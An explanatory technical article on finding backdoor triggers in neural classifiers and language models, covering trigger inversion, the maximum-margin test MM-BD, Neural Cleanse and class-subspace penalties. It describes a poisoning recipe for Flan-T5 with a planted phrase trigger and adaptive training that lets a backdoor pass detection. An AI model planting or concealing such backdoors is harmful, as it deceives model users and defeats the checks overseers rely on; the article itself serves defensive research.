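# Searching discrete inputs of neural networks for adversarial and trigger-like maxima

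## The search problem: discrete inputs, margins and hidden triggers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for instance a film review to "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers in current research are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Anyone who can tamper with those examples can plant a backdoor, also called a Trojan, so that the network behaves normally unless the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The target class is the class the attacker wants the trigger to produce.

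Someone who receives a trained network and suspects a backdoor can look for the trigger by searching for inputs that push the network unusually strongly towards one class. This is called trigger inversion. In images, a pixel can take any brightness, so the search can improve an input through small, continuous changes. Text and bit strings are made of separate symbols, so the search has to move in discrete steps.

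Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *CSO-LLM*. They trained two copies of Flan-T5-small, a small language model from Google, to label film reviews as positive or negative. For one copy, they added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. The poisoned copy then labelled every negative test review containing the phrase as positive, an attack success rate (the share of inputs that a trigger sends to the target class) of 100%. On ordinary reviews, it was right 90.9% of the time, against 92% for the clean copy. A buyer without a clean copy for comparison could not tell from the 90.9% accuracy that the model was poisoned. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) explain in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* that a successful backdoor leaves accuracy on clean examples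 intact, so a drop in accuracy is not a reliable warning sign.

### Logits and margins

A neural classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit. A standard function, the softmax, then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The margin of a class is its own score minus the highest score among the other classes. Writing g_c(x) for the logit of class c at input x:

margin of c at x = g_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of g_k(x)

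If three classes have logits 4, 1 and −2, their margins are 3, −3 and −6. Only the winning class has a positive margin, which measures how decisively it wins.

Some papers compute margins from probabilities instead of logits. This matters for a search because the softmax limits probability margins to at most 1, so inputs with very different logit margins can look almost the same. With two classes, for example, logit margins of 10 and 20 both correspond to probability margins above 0.9999.

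### One input, many inputs, or any input

The same algorithms serve three rather different problems, and a result on one of them says little about the others.

In the most familiar search problem, the searcher starts from a given input and looks for a nearby one that the classifier gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes this as an evasion attack and calls the altered input an adversarial example. In an example from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), a news classifier labelled a report about the centenary of Soweto "World" with 57% confidence. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Such a search only has to succeed on that one report, and the same typo may have no effect in another article.

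A universal trigger has to mislead the classifier on many inputs at once. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for a short sequence z that minimises

the average over inputs x of L(target class, f(z; x))

where f(z; x) is the classifier's output when z stands in front of x, and the loss L is a number that is small when that output agrees with the target class. For a sentiment classifier their search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Placed before positive reviews, those three words cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Nobody had planted a backdoor in this model; the words exploit associations that ordinary training had left behind. "Universal trigger" is therefore a wider term than "trigger" in the sense of a planted pattern, and finding one does not prove that a backdoor exists.

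A defender who wants such proof needs some further measurement. For images, Xiang and colleagues measure size. For every pair of classes they seek the smallest change to the pixels that, added to all images of one class, sends most of them to the other. Earlier work on clean networks had found that moving a whole class takes a much larger change than moving a single image. A backdoor upsets this pattern, because the attacker has taught the network a small change that works on the whole class. For text, Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, score a candidate phrase z for target class t by

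the average over clean reviews x of p(t | x, z) − p(s | x, z)

where s is the true class of x, the reviews all come from classes other than t, and p is the model's probability once z has joined the review and the instruction. (They write the expression with the opposite sign and minimise it.) With two classes this is the average probability margin of the target class.

In the remaining problem, the search is given no inputs. For each class, *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) searches for the input, of any kind, with the largest logit margin. The main image experiments start from 30 random pixel patterns, increase the margin from each, and keep the highest result. The search needs no clean examples, and the input it finds doesn't have to resemble a photograph. The maximum-margin test is based on the expectation that a backdoor's target class will reach a far higher maximum than the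 other classes.

### Why a gradient gives no valid step

The gradient of a score measures how fast the score would rise if each number in the input increased slightly. Gradient ascent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of the gradient. This is straightforward for images because a pixel value can move from 0.50 to 0.51 and remain valid. If a step takes a value outside the permitted range of 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues move it back to the nearest permitted value, which is called projection. The set of possible images is also convex, meaning that any point on the straight line between two images is also an image.

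Text lacks this property. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The network replaces this vector with an embedding, a shorter list of real numbers that it has learned for the token. The gradient with respect to the embedding is easy to compute, but moving the embedding of "good" slightly uphill generally produces a list of numbers that belongs to no token. Similarly, a bit can be 0 or 1 but not 0.1. A feasible input is one that can really occur, such as a sequence of actual tokens, and a small gradient step from one feasible input almost never ends at another.

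Discrete inputs rule out ordinary gradient steps, but the gradient can still guide the search, so *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in concluding that the discrete input space "precludes gradient-based search". Ebrahimi and colleagues use the gradient to rank possible token swaps. If the current token has embedding e and its replacement has embedding e′, the estimated change in the loss is the dot product of e′ − e and the gradient. Wallace and colleagues use this form, while Ebrahimi and colleagues do the equivalent calculation on one-hot vectors. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the two tokens. Since the new token may be far away, the estimate can be badly wrong, and only running the model on the changed text gives the true score.

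Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Li and colleagues put the largest vocabularies at about 150,000 tokens, which allows 150,000³, or over 3 quadrillion, three-token triggers. A machine that scored a million of them per second would need about 107 years. Even the 30,000-token vocabulary assumed in the same group's 2025 paper allows 27 trillion. In later experiments, the group searched only the roughly 58,000 English-text tokens in the vocabulary of Qwen3, a family of language models, arguing that a sensible attacker would avoid conspicuous foreign scripts. This restriction still leaves about 195 trillion three-token triggers.

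The search is hard because a token's effect on the score can depend on the other tokens. If each token instead added a fixed amount regardless of its neighbours, the searcher could test the 150,000 candidates for each of the three positions separately and combine the best ones, which would take only 450,000 evaluations despite the size of the search space.

### What the searcher can see

A black-box searcher can submit inputs and observe outputs. A white-box searcher also has the weights and can use them to compute gradients. NIST defines white-box knowledge more strictly, to include the training data, and uses "gray-box" for the cases in between. By that standard, most people who inspect a finished network for backdoors are gray-box searchers, since they have the weights but have never seen the training set. The literature on search usually still calls them white-box, because the algorithm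 depends on the gradient.

Some black-box services return only the predicted label. Their users can count how many inputs a candidate trigger flips, but they cannot compute a margin, so they cannot tell a candidate that nearly flips an input from one that has little effect. Other services return probabilities, which also let a searcher compute the logit margin, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the corresponding probabilities. This fails when the service rounds the probability of a very confident prediction to exactly 1.

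The gradient mainly reduces the number of queries. Suppose a searcher has a three-token candidate, a vocabulary of 150,000 and 50 clean reviews to test it on. Scoring every single-token replacement exactly would take about 450,000 runs of the model per review, or 22.5 million in total. A white-box searcher can estimate the effects of all those replacements from one forward and one backward pass per review, then score only the most promising few exactly.

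Defenders also differ in what else they have to work with. Li and colleagues assume a small set of clean examples from each class, 50 in their experiments, but no clean model for comparison and no hint about the trigger. Wang and colleagues assume no clean examples either.

### A trigger in five bits

A very small example makes the difficulty visible. The input consists of five bits, x1 to x5, each 0 or 1, and the logit margin of the target class is

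x1 + x2 − (x3 + x4 + x5) + 6·max(0, x3 + x4 + x5 − 2)

Bits 1 and 2 stand for intrinsic features, those that genuinely belong to the class, as praise belongs to positive reviews. Each adds 1 to the margin. Bits 3, 4 and 5 together form the trigger. Each of them costs 1, and the last term stays at zero until all three are on, when it contributes 6. (A term of the form max(0, ·) is the standard building block of many neural networks, so a real network could contain exactly this formula.) Only the number of natural bits and the number of trigger bits matter, so twelve values cover all 32 inputs:

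| Trigger bits on | Example with both natural bits on | Margin, both natural bits on | Margin, one natural bit on | Margin, no natural bit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11000 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 11100 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 11110 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 11111 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The best input without any trigger bit is 11000, the natural optimum, with a margin of 2. The best input overall is 11111, with a margin of 5. Even 00111, which has the trigger but no natural features, has a larger margin than the natural optimum.

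Suppose a search starts at 11000 and changes one bit at a time, accepting a change only if the margin rises. Each of the five possible changes, switching off a natural bit or switching on a trigger bit, lowers the margin from 2 to 1, so the search stops. The input 11000 is a local maximum because no single change improves it, although a better input exists. Looking two changes ahead does not help, because all ten pairs of changes give a margin of 0. Of the ten ways to change three bits, nine give −1 and one gives 5.

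The slopes at 11000 don't help find the trigger either. If we treat the bits as real numbers, the slope is +1 for each natural bit and −1 for each trigger bit, because the last term is flat there. A gradient step of size 0.1 leads to (1.1, 1.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1), which is not a string of bits and is further from the trigger than 11000.

With 32 inputs, anyone can find the 5 by checking the whole table. The example matters because a three-token trigger could produce a landscape of the same shape among quadrillions of candidates. The case is deliberately hard because only the complete trigger works, and its individual parts lead a search away from it.

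In trained models, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to print a fixed hostile sentence whenever a five-token trigger appeared, then tested random selections of the trigger's tokens. In Google's small gemma-3-270m, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B models responded strongly to three or more tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers, which makes it closer to the five-bit example. The researchers saw no clear relation to model size or training method, so a searcher cannot tell in advance whether part of a trigger will work.

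The film-review classifiers also give a faint partial signal. When Li and colleagues ranked about 30,000 single tokens by average probability margin alone, "seriously" came 830th. That is within the top 3%, far higher than an all-or-nothing trigger would allow, but the ranking is led by words such as "Effective" and "adept", which favour a positive verdict for ordinary reasons. In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues added a penalty for resemblance to genuine members of the target class, and "seriously" rose into the top five for all five poisoned models.

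## The maximum margin as evidence of a backdoor

In the five-bit example, the input with the largest margin contained the complete trigger. If real backdoors have the same effect, a defender can detect them without recovering the trigger. MM-BD, the maximum-margin test of Wang and colleagues, is based on this idea.

### From margins to a p-value

For each class c, MM-BD runs projected gradient ascent from 30 random images to search for the largest logit margin over X, the set of permitted inputs. Each run stops when the relative change between two steps falls below one part in 100,000. The largest margin from the 30 runs is the maximum-margin statistic r_c. Because an input in X has this margin, r_c may be lower than the true maximum but never higher.

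A network with K classes has K such statistics. Call the largest r_max. The other K − 1 show what classes without a backdoor look like, and Wang and colleagues fit a probability distribution to them, the null distribution. In their experiments this is a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values. H0(r) is the fitted probability that one ordinary class scores below r. The p-value is

p = 1 − H0(r_max)^(K−1)

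If the margins of K − 1 ordinary classes were independent, H0(r_max)^(K−1) would be the probability that all of them fell below r_max, and p would be the probability that at least one reached it. When p is below 0.05, the test reports a backdoor and names the class with the largest margin as the target. This inference step comes from the earlier detector of Xiang and colleagues.

In a hypothetical ten-class network, the largest margin is 8.0 and the other nine are 3.5, 4.0, 4.5, 4.5, 5.0, 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 and 7.0, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 1. A gamma distribution with the same mean and variance has 99.55% of its probability below 8.0, so p = 1 − 0.9955⁹, or about 0.04, and the test reports a backdoor. If the largest margin were 7.5, 98.74% of the probability would lie below it and p would be about 0.11. The test would then not report a backdoor, even though a single ordinary class would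 exceed 7.5 only about 1.3% of the time.

Nine values are very few for estimating the upper tail of a distribution. The procedure is also biased towards false alarms, because in a clean network the largest margin comes from the same distribution as the others, and leaving it out makes the fitted tail too thin. A two-class network, such as the film-review classifier, leaves only one value, which is not enough to fit a distribution.

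The test also fails if the attacker makes every class a target, because no ordinary class remains for comparison. Even then, Wang and colleagues found that a fixed threshold on the margin almost perfectly separated the classes of ten such networks from those of ten clean ones. But a defender needs some outside knowledge of what clean networks look like to choose that threshold.

### Why a backdoor should raise the margin

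Wang and colleagues attribute the large margin to overfitting. Photographs of birds differ in species, angle and lighting, so the features that identify a bird vary. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, and it has to outweigh everything in the image that points to the true class. They suggest that the network overfits this repeated pattern, so the trigger raises the target class's logit and lowers the other logits, both of which increase the margin.

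To illustrate the second effect, they took two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One was clean and the other had a one-pixel backdoor with "deer" as its target. They searched each network for the input with the highest deer logit, without trying to lower the other logits. Those logits were still much lower in the backdoored network. The comparison covers only two networks, but it shows why the margin might be more useful for detection than the logit alone.

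Maximising the logit and computing the margin afterwards can also cause false alarms. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best input for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", possibly because the two objects look similar. Classes that overlap like this get small margins, so a class without such an overlap can look like an outlier. Maximising the margin directly avoids many of these false alarms.

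Wang and colleagues also offer a derivation for a linear model, where the logit of class c is the dot product w_c · x. Suppose the model classifies every training example correctly with a margin of at least τ, including the poisoned ones. Let x be a clean image from a source class s, meaning a class whose images the attacker wants to redirect. Let v be a trigger that the attacker adds to x, changing the label to the target class t. Then

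w_s · x − w_t · x ≥ τ

w_t · (x + v) − w_s · (x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two inequalities removes x:

w_t · v − w_s · v ≥ 2τ

They conclude that the target class has a maximum margin of at least 2τ, while ordinary training examples guarantee only τ.

The derivation does not establish this in general. The last inequality compares t only with s, whereas the margin depends on all the other classes. If the attacker poisons images from every other class, the same argument covers each of them. The inequality also evaluates the model at v, the trigger by itself. In the experiments, the chessboard and one-pixel triggers only brighten pixels, so v is a valid, nearly black image. A trigger that darkens pixels has negative entries, so v is not a valid image and gives no bound on the maximum over valid images.

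Even where the bound holds, another class may have a larger margin. This happens in an invented linear model with two classes and six on/off features. The source class has logit x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 and the target class has logit 2·x5 + x6, where x5 is the trigger. Each clean source example has exactly one of the first four features on, and each clean target example has only x6 on. Every training example, poisoned or clean, then has a margin of 1, and the trigger alone has a margin of 2, as the derivation requires. But the target class's margin can reach at most 3, with only x5 and x6 on, while the source class's margin reaches 4 with only its own four features on, so the test would wrongly pick the source class.

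The argument for linear models also does not transfer directly to neural networks. In any classifier that meets the assumptions, adding the trigger to a clean source image raises the target class's score relative to the source class's from −τ or less to τ or more, a change of at least 2τ. In a linear model the trigger has the same effect on every input, so the trigger alone produces a score difference equal to this change. In a neural network the effect depends on the rest of the image, so the assumptions guarantee a margin of only τ at the poisoned image, the same as for any other training example. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023) gives a version of the argument for networks that treats the trigger as a very small change. Its inequality bounds the slope of the score difference in the direction of the trigger, but a steep slope at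 one image does not imply a high maximum elsewhere. The case for using the maximum margin as evidence of a backdoor therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Tests for unusually small triggers

Earlier detectors look for a different sign of a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that sends images from the other classes to a given class. It optimises a mask m and a pattern p, which change an image x into

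(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The objective favours the chosen class and penalises large masks. If that class is the target of a planted patch, a small mask should be enough.

The verdict depends on how far the smallest mask lies from the rest. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse takes the median mask size and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. It then computes

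anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

and reports a backdoor if the index is above 2. In the experiments of *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021), this threshold sometimes produced very high false positive rates. The search itself can also fail. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), it can get stuck in a local minimum and miss even patch triggers, the type it assumes. It can also find a nearly perfect trigger for a class that nobody has poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one pattern that it recovered for "airplane" looked like an airplane.

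Unlike MM-BD, Neural Cleanse and the detector by Xiang and colleagues assume something about how the trigger alters an image. But they give the defender a candidate trigger to try on clean images, whereas MM-BD produces an input with a large margin, which may not work as a trigger when combined with other inputs.

### Results on images, speech and point clouds

For their CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues used five triggers:

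- a chessboard pattern that very slightly brightens alternate pixels across the image
- a single brighter pixel
- a 3×3 patch of random noise
- a 3×3 patch of one colour
- a 3×3 patch blended faintly into the image

They tried each trigger with one source class and with all nine, training 30 networks for each of the ten combinations, plus 30 clean networks. A detection counted only if the test also identified the correct target class. The table lists the detection rates with one source class first, then with nine.

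| Trigger | MM-BD | Neural Cleanse | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 87% / 90% | 67% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| One pixel | 83% / 100% | 57% / 37% | 93% / 100% |
| Noise patch | 90% / 100% | 93% / 97% | 23% / 13% |
| One-colour patch | 77% / 100% | 90% / 77% | 17% / 23% |
| Blended patch | 87% / 100% | 37% / 33% | 47% / 63% |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 13% | 43% | 23% |

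Neural Cleanse does well on solid patches, and the detector by Xiang and colleagues does well on small additive changes, which are the triggers they assume. MM-BD never falls below 77%, though it is not the best in every row. It took 27 seconds per network, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

The same experiments covered three other image sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, MM-BD detected 90% to 100% of the attacks in the main comparison and flagged no clean networks. In an additional test, however, it detected only six of ten chessboard backdoors. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, it detected 73% to 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of clean networks. On TinyImageNet, it detected nine of ten backdoored networks and flagged none of the ten clean ones.

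A threshold of 0.05 should in theory produce 5% false positives. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher rate on CIFAR-10 to having only nine values for the null distribution. Across all their CIFAR-10 networks, lowering the threshold to 0.005 removed the false positives but reduced the detection rate from 91% to 82%. When one class had far more training images than the others, clean networks could also become overconfident about that class and fail the test. Wang and colleagues suspect that a similar imbalance caused the false positives on traffic signs.

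Wang and colleagues also tested MM-BD on spoken commands and on point clouds, which represent objects as sets of points in space. For spoken commands, with a trigger that covered 40 of the 8,000 values in a recording, it correctly classified all ten clean and all ten backdoored networks. For point clouds, it correctly classified eight of ten clean networks and seven of ten backdoored ones. Clean point-cloud classifiers can contain "intrinsic backdoors", patterns that cause widespread misclassification although nobody planted them. Wang and colleagues suggest that this explains the weaker result.

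MM-BD did less well in later tests by Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), the last two of whom had also worked on MM-BD. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* used the lowest poisoning rate that still produced a successful attack. On CIFAR-10 with one source class, MM-BD detected 66% of attacks with the noise patch, 52% with the blended patch and 32% with the chessboard. Earlier experiments had detected 87% of chessboard attacks, but with 4% of the training images poisoned rather than 0.2%. MM-BD detected none of the single-source attacks that warped the image or reduced its colour depth. It also flagged 14% of clean networks on CIFAR-10, 24% on traffic signs and 22% on TinyImageNet.

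Yang and colleagues give two reasons. First, when few training samples are poisoned, the trigger may add too little to the target class's margin to make it an outlier. Second, some classes have intrinsic features so distinctive that their margins are large even without a backdoor, which can either cause a false alarm or hide the real target. To correct for this, they penalized the intrinsic features of the class under test, which raised the single-source chessboard result from 32% to 78%.

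MM-BD's performance also depends on the network's architecture. *ArcGen* (2025), which proposes a competing detector, reports that MM-BD's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.94 across architectures on ImageNet classifiers with a patch backdoor. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. A good result on one architecture is therefore weak evidence that the test will work on another.

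### An attacker who trains the margin down

An attacker who knows about the test can train the network to pass it. Wang and colleagues tried this by adding the target class's maximum margin to the training loss, so that training kept the backdoor while reducing the margin. Training then alternates between searching for an input with a large target margin and changing the weights to lower that margin.

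With a strong enough penalty, MM-BD no longer detected the backdoor. The attacker lost some attack success and accuracy on clean images, and had to do more computation. Ordinary training took 35 minutes for 60 passes through the data, while one pass of the new procedure took 62 minutes. A stronger version, which also raised the margins of the other classes, produced a network with an attack success rate of 96%, clean accuracy of 88.75% and a p-value of 0.34, but one pass took 642 minutes.

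Wang and colleagues reply that such an attacker needs full control of training, not just the ability to insert poisoned examples, and has to solve a slow optimisation problem. They also report that their repair method reduced the average success rate of the simpler version of this attack to 2.3%. The conference's summary review still listed the lack of robustness to adaptive attacks as a concern, and Wang and colleagues accepted the review without changes.

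Their reply should only partly reassure someone who has downloaded a finished network. The supplier may well have trained it, and an extra hour, or even eleven, on one graphics processor is not much of an obstacle. An attacker does not always need to control training either. Yang and colleagues designed an attack that only alters training data. MM-BD detected 40% of its noise-patch backdoors on CIFAR-10 and none of its chessboard ones. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also poisons only the training data. Its target class had a maximum margin of 5.03, within the other classes' range of 4.73 to 5.96, and the p-value was 0.99.

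### Repairing a network by limiting its margins

If a backdoor depends on unusually strong internal signals, limiting those signals may disable it. Wang and colleagues' first repair method, MM-BM, puts an upper limit on each neuron's output and leaves the weights unchanged. It looks for the lowest limits that keep accuracy at 95% or more on a small clean set. With 20 images per class, it reduced the attack success rate of the nine-source noise patch from 99.9% to 1.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.6%. The chessboard attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time because its faint pattern affects many neurons slightly, so few reach their limits.

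MM-BM does not actually include the margin in its objective. The 2023 follow-up by Wang, Miller and Kesidis does, choosing the limits to minimise

average squared change in the logits on clean images + λ × average maximum margin over all classes

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The procedure alternates between two steps. With the limits fixed, it uses gradient ascent from many starting points to find inputs with large margins. It then holds those inputs fixed and adjusts the limits to reduce their margins without changing the logits of clean images too much. Averaging over many starting points matters because the network may have several high peaks, and lowering only the highest could leave a usable backdoor.

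On CIFAR-10, with 50 clean images per class, the follow-up method reduced the chessboard attack's average success rate to 26%, compared with 82% for MM-BM. The results varied so much between networks that some repairs must have failed. Both methods brought the average below 10% for the other five attacks, so the margin term made little difference to them. Most of the reduction seems to come from limiting neuron outputs, which makes these repairs weaker evidence for the maximum-margin theory than they might appear. The follow-up method also reduced the accuracy of networks without a backdoor from 91.4% to 87.5%.

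Wang and colleagues got better results by running the original and repaired networks together. If the two disagree on an input, or their confidence differs by an unusual amount, the system treats the input as containing a trigger and corrects the decision. With this method, the average attack success rate was at most 3.4% for each of the six attacks.

### What changes when inputs are discrete

The definition of the maximum margin also works for discrete inputs. If X contains all token sequences of a given length, it is a finite set, so each class has a largest margin. The length has to be part of the definition because a longer sequence can contain more words that favour a class. The same p-value calculation works if there are enough classes.

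For discrete inputs, however, projected gradient ascent no longer computes the maximum margin. In text, the token nearest the new point may be the one the search just left, which cancels the step, or it may have a lower score. Relaxation methods try to address this. Wang and colleagues themselves warn that gradient-based MM-BD may perform poorly on language and other categorical data, and they suggest alternatives such as genetic algorithms.

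Random restarts also become less useful with a large vocabulary. In the five-bit example, a search that always makes the best single change reaches 11111 from any start with at least two trigger bits on. Half of all strings qualify, so 30 random starts would almost certainly include one. If a three-token trigger had a landscape of the same shape and the vocabulary had 150,000 tokens, the probability that a random start had at least two of the three tokens in place would be about 1 in 7.5 billion.

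A search that stops at a local maximum can underestimate a backdoored class's maximum margin and make the class look normal. A better search can correct this error, but on text it may also find strings of ordinary approving words with margins as large as the trigger's.

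## Inputs that score high without being the trigger

Even a search that always finds the largest margin can miss the trigger, because another input may have a larger margin. In the five-bit example, the best input contained the complete trigger partly because the natural bits and the trigger bits could all be on at once. Suppose instead that at most three bits may be on, and that each natural bit adds 2 to the margin rather than 1. The trigger alone, 00111, still has a margin of 3, but 11000 has a margin of 4, and no permitted input has a larger one. An exhaustive search would return 11000 and miss the trigger.

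A search for a phrase of fixed length has a similar limit, because each word of praise in a candidate takes a place that a trigger word could have filled.

### Words of praise outrank the trigger

In the Flan-T5-small model with the "Tell me seriously." backdoor, the trigger word "seriously" ranks 830th among about 30,000 single tokens on M, the score that Li and colleagues minimise. M is the average probability margin with its sign reversed, so a lower M means a stronger push towards the target class. The M for "seriously" is 0.798, compared with 0.241 for the top-ranked token, "Effective". The next tokens are "eficient" (Romanian for "efficient"), "adept" and "Handy".

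The complete trigger scores far better, with an M of −0.9883, close to the limit of −1. But it ranks only 1,892nd among the three-token candidates, and the top candidate, "rolls deeply eficient", reaches −0.9990. Five of the top 20 candidates contain "seriously", usually next to praise, as in "MUST seriously rivet". So the search has found part of the trigger, but the score doesn't distinguish it from other words such as "rivet", which also appears in five of the top 20.

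The margin also fails as a detection statistic. With single tokens, the strongest push in the poisoned model is towards "negative", from the word "bland" (0.064, measured on positive reviews), so the test would identify the wrong target class. The gap between the best tokens for the two classes is about 0.18 in the poisoned model and 0.22 in the clean copy, so a rule based on it would flag the clean copy first. With three tokens, the best margin is 0.9990 in the poisoned model and 0.9967 in the clean one. The softmax compresses values this close to 1, but using logits would not put the trigger first. If every review had the same margin, the 0.9967 that ordinary praise reaches in the clean model would correspond to a logit margin of 6.4, and the trigger's 0.9883 in the poisoned model to one of 5.1.

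### Why a blacklist can remove the trigger too

One remedy is to exclude words that are typical of the class. The defender can find these words by giving the model each token on its own and selecting those it labels "positive" with high probability. A list written by hand will have gaps, and for many classification tasks nobody has written one.

In the poisoned model, however, "seriously" alone gets a probability of at least 0.98, so a threshold of 0.9 would remove it along with the praise. The defender could also exclude a fixed number of tokens, starting with the most positive. "Seriously" is 521st on that list, so it stays only if the defender excludes 520 or fewer. Even then, at least 309 of the 829 tokens ahead of it in the margin ranking remain. Li and colleagues build their triggers one token at a time and keep only 20 candidates at each step, so "seriously" would drop out at the start.

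Li and colleagues (2025) took the probabilities from Flan-T5 before it was fine-tuned on the poisoned reviews. A threshold of 0.8 for "positive" excluded 3,088 tokens, but not "seriously" or some foreign words of praise. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would have excluded 10,148 tokens, about a third of the vocabulary, and they warn that a blacklist this large may delete parts of the trigger. The approach also needs an earlier version of the model that the defender can trust, because the original problem returns if that version already contains the backdoor.

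### Penalising movement towards the target class

Praise and the trigger lead to the same label, but they may change the network's internal activations differently. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), which Yang and colleagues first developed for images, relies on this difference when it penalizes intrinsic features.

In the text version by Li and colleagues, φ(x) is the list of numbers that one chosen layer computes for the last token of a prompt containing review x. This list has the same length for every prompt, and it reflects the earlier tokens as well. Take a review x from another class, a genuine review x′ from the target class, and a candidate trigger z. The penalty compares two differences:

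a = φ(x with z added) − φ(x)

b = φ(x′) − φ(x)

The first is the change that the candidate causes. The second is the change that would take the review to a genuine member of the target class. Their cosine similarity is

(a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The penalty C is its average over all pairs of x and x′. With two classes and 50 clean reviews from each, there are 2,500 pairs.

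A simpler penalty would compare a with φ(x′) itself, but it can fall mostly on the trigger. In an invented example with two activations, the first is common to all reviews and the second reflects sentiment. A negative review is at (10, 1) and a positive one at (10, 3). A word of praise moves the negative review by (0, 1), and a trigger moves it by (1, 0). Compared with b, which is (0, 2), praise has a similarity of 1 and the trigger 0, as intended. Compared with (10, 3), praise has a similarity of only 0.29 and the trigger 0.96. In their experiments, Li and colleagues detected far fewer of the three-word backdoors with the simpler penalty.

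On the poisoned film-review model, the similarities for several high-scoring phrases of praise were mostly positive, but those for the trigger, "Tell me seriously", peaked slightly below zero. The trigger therefore produces the label "positive" without making the review's activations more like those of a genuinely positive review.

The search then looks for the candidate with the lowest

J = M + λC

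where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For "seriously", M is 0.798 and C is 0.100, so with λ = 50

J = 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.798

"Effective" has an M of 0.241 and a C of 0.327, which gives a J of 16.591. It falls from first place to 2,354th, while "seriously" rises from 830th to second. The table lists these and three other tokens, with J calculated from the published M and C.

| Token | M | C | J | Rank by M | Published rank by J |
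|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.59 | 1 | 2,354 |
| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 18.77 | 3 | 4,350 |
| MUST | 0.422 | 0.213 | 11.07 | 5 | 724 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 12.34 | 7 | 554 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.80 | 830 | 2 |

Some of the published ranks do not fit the formula. "MUST" has a lower J than "infectious", so it should rank higher, but the paper places it 170 positions lower. The exact ranks may therefore be unreliable, though the gap between "seriously" and the praise words is large.

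With λ at 50, the margin has very little influence on the order, because the largest possible difference in M between two candidates, 2, counts only as much as a difference of 0.04 in C. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of a change, so a word with almost no effect on the model could have a low C. After the search, the defender uses the margins of the best candidates to decide whether the model has a backdoor. Since the penalty has pushed praise down the list, a class without a backdoor should be unlikely to reach a large margin. With only two classes, Li and colleagues report a backdoor if the margin exceeds 0.9.

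In the modified five-bit example, a penalty of 1.5 for each natural bit lowers the score of 11000 from 4 to 1. The trigger 00111 keeps its score of 3 and becomes the best permitted input. But a search that starts at 11000 and changes one bit at a time still stops there, because each trigger bit lowers the score by 1 until all three are on.

### Choosing the layer and λ

The penalty depends on which layer supplies φ and on the value of λ. A defender with no clean model, and no example of the backdoor, cannot simply test which settings work. Li and colleagues solve this by planting a backdoor of their own in copies of the suspect model:

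1. They fine-tune ten copies on random subsets of the small clean set.
2. They fine-tune ten more copies with a known backdoor, using the meaningless trigger "nb cf" and a randomly chosen target class.
3. For each layer, they measure the cosine similarities for the known trigger and choose the layer where these peak at the most negative value.
4. They run the detector on all 20 copies with different values of λ. They keep the value that detects the most planted backdoors, with the right target class, while flagging fewer than 10% of the copies without one.

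This gave a λ of 30 for the main experiments. The chosen layers were the fourth decoder block in Flan-T5-small and layer 18 in Qwen3-0.6B.

If the suspect model already has a backdoor, the ten "clean" copies may well keep it, since a short fine-tuning run on clean examples does not reliably remove one. A detector that correctly flags those copies would then seem to raise false alarms, and the procedure could favour a λ that misses the original backdoor. The good detection results on poisoned models suggest that this did little harm in practice. The exact value of λ may not matter much either, since in the 2025 experiments, which used an earlier form of the penalty, "seriously" and "Tell seriously" stayed within the top 20 over a wide range of values.

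### Natural backdoors in images

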